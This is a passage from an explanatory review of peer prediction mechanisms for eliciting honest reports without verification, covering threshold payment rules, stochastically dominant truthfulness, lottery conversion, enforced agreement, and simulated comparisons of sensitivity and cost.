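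The ideal rule would concentrate the incentive on the difference the employer cares about. Let U* be the joint distribution of reports when Alice is careful and Bob does quick checks. Kong proves that it is almost optimal to pay Alice slightly more than 10 if her reports are at least as informative as U*, and nothing otherwise. Reports are at least as informative as U* if distorting them could produce U*. Bob receives slightly more than 1 on the same terms. Alice can't turn the results of a quick check into those of a careful one, so she has to do the careful check to be paid, and the employer keeps almost all of the 39.

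This threshold rule needs the exact distribution of reports, and so infinitely many questions. Because it is also a volume score whose entire weight lies at U*, Kong can approximate it with polynomial weights that peak near U*. The peak narrows as a parameter α grows, and a large enough α brings the employer within any given margin of the optimum. With two answers, the approximation takes 2(α − 2) questions. The peaks Kong plots, with α equal to 20, 50 and 100, would need 36, 96 and 196 questions.

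Honest reporting remains exactly dominant at every stage of the approximation, under every prior. The guarantee about effort is weaker because it requires the employer to know the cost of each kind of effort and how the signals would be distributed if everyone worked as hard as possible. Alice and Bob must also settle on the equilibrium that is best for whichever of them gains less, and ignore small gains from changing their effort. The result limits their average payments but not how much those payments vary.

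### When payments have unequal value

Suppose a peer-grading course passes every student whose score isn't negative. Under the determinant mechanism, a student who gives every essay the same mark always scores zero and passes, while an honest student risks a negative score and failure. Stochastically dominant truthfulness rules out this advantage because, when the peer is honest, an honest student is at least as likely to reach any given score as a student using any other strategy.

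Small details of a mechanism can decide whether it has this property. Take agreement beyond chance with two shared questions. If the designer uses each question once for the reward and once for the deduction and averages the two results, honest diners score −1 with probability 2.9%. Someone who always says "yes" never does. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem disappears with two answers if one question serves only for the reward and the other only for the deduction:

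| | Scores +1 | Scores 0 | Scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 17.5% | 70.5% | 12.0% |
| Always says "yes" | 14.8% | 70.5% | 14.8% |

Always saying "yes" is now both less likely to win and more likely to lose.

The *peer truth serum*, which pays for matches as the 1/p mechanism does, fails for a different reason. Its largest prize is for matching on the rare answer. An honest diner wins this prize 6% of the time, while one who always says "no" wins it 18% of the time. Always saying "no" earns less on average, but someone who cares only about the largest prize would still do it.

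### Turning payments into lottery tickets

A lottery can make any truthful mechanism with bounded payments work for agents who are not risk-neutral. The designer subtracts the lowest possible payment from the agent's payment and divides by the range of possible payments. The result is the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two outcomes, every agent who would rather win than lose wants the highest chance of winning, and honest reporting gives them that. Miller and colleagues had suggested this for risk-averse agents, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it works for everyone who prefers more to less.

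The lottery was analysed assuming an honest peer, but it also preserves dominance when applied to the determinant mechanism. The chance of winning is a constant plus a multiple of the original payment, so honesty maximises it under every prior and whatever consistent strategy the peer uses. However, honesty improves the odds only slightly. Under the order-averaged four-question rule, an honest diner wins 33.64% of the time, compared with 33.33% for a diner who never tastes anything. The prize must therefore be $131 to cover 40 cents of effort, and the designer pays out $44 per diner on average. Paying the order-averaged amounts directly would cost the same if no diner could lose money.

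Zhang and colleagues measure this weakness with *sensitivity*, the rate at which the expected score rises with effort divided by the standard deviation of the score. When sensitivity is higher, the designer can usually get the same effort for less money. A single lottery wastes much of the information in a long list of questions. For output agreement on n questions, using a single lottery divides the sensitivity by √n.

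*Partition rounding* recovers part of the loss. The designer splits the questions into K separate groups, runs the mechanism and a lottery in each, and averages the results. If the groups are independent and honesty gives the best distribution in each, honesty also gives the best distribution for the average. The average is √K times as sensitive as a lottery based on one group.

### Fixing the number of "yes" answers

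*Enforced agreement*, which Zhang and colleagues designed for yes-or-no questions, needs no lottery. The designer decides in advance how many reports of each kind to count from each diner, say eight "yes" and two "no". If a diner reports nine "yes" and one "no", the designer changes one "yes", chosen at random, to "no". The diner then scores one point for each match with the peer.

Under output agreement, diners had a reason to hide bad meals because "yes" was more likely to match. Here the final number of "yes" reports is fixed, so a diner can only change which restaurants get them. A diner could swap the reports on a good meal and a bad one. Moving the "yes" to the bad meal lowers its chance of a match from 0.854 to 0.667, and moving the "no" to the good meal lowers its chance from 0.333 to 0.146. Every deviation amounts to a number of such swaps, and each swap makes high scores less likely.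 The argument starts from the diner's whole list of signals, so it also covers joint-task strategies if the peer is honest.

Any quota works as long as tastes are positively correlated. But if the peer swaps the two answers, the diner should too, so honesty isn't dominant. With three answers, the property holds only if, for each answer, the chance that a peer gives it is the same for everyone whose own signal is a different answer. Star ratings are unlikely to meet this condition, since people who would give four stars are more likely to expect a five from others than people who would give one. A designer who knows the distribution of the peer's signals given the agent's can still make honesty best on average by calculating the most favourable way to change the reports.

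For the diners and 100 questions, the sensitivities at full effort are as follows:

| Mechanism | What the designer must know | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced agreement, 82 "yes" | Positive correlation and the share of "yes" | 1.29 |
| Enforced agreement, 50 "yes" | Positive correlation | 0.88 |
| Peer truth serum with lotteries | Positive correlation and the share of "yes" | 0.82 |
| Agreement beyond chance, 50 separate pairs | Positive correlation | 0.72 |
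| Order-averaged determinant rule, one lottery | Nothing about the prior | 0.16 |

The lottery makes the determinant rule less sensitive. Without it, the rule's sensitivity is 1.39 with 100 questions, but students could then avoid negative scores by giving every essay the same mark.

### Simulated tests of effort and cost

Zhang and colleagues compared mechanisms in simulations based on two sets of real labels. In the first, 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. In the second, 110 people assigned one of four sentiments to each of 300 tweets. They estimated how the labels depended on the true answers, then generated 20,000 sets of reports for a fully diligent worker and 20,000 for one who worked on 80% of the questions.

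With two answers, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the mechanisms with stochastically dominant truthfulness, except when the share of one answer was within about three percentage points of one half, where the peer truth serum did better. Even with a quota of half "yes", which requires no estimate of the shares, enforced agreement outperformed the peer truth serum in most settings. With four answers, enforced agreement loses its guarantee of stochastically dominant truthfulness. The peer truth serum with partition rounding was the most sensitive mechanism that kept this guarantee.

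A second simulation measured the payments needed to get workers to exert effort. Fifty workers each labelled 50 of 500 compounds, with five workers per compound, and a worker's cost was the square of their effort. Zhang and colleagues paid a fixed bonus for scores above the 75th percentile of simulated scores. They compared this with the smallest payments that any truthful mechanism could achieve with pay proportional to scores. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus required the smallest payments, especially when the quota matched the actual share of each answer, and its advantage grew with the level of effort required. These totals leave out the requirement that pay cover each worker's costs. Because the workers were simulated, the results don't show how people would respond to such bonuses.

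The threshold has to be fixed before the scores are known. If a course instead gives an A to the top quarter of students, each student's grade also depends on other students' scores, which are correlated with their own. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student might then improve their chance of a high rank by changing that correlation, even with a strategy that lowers their own score.
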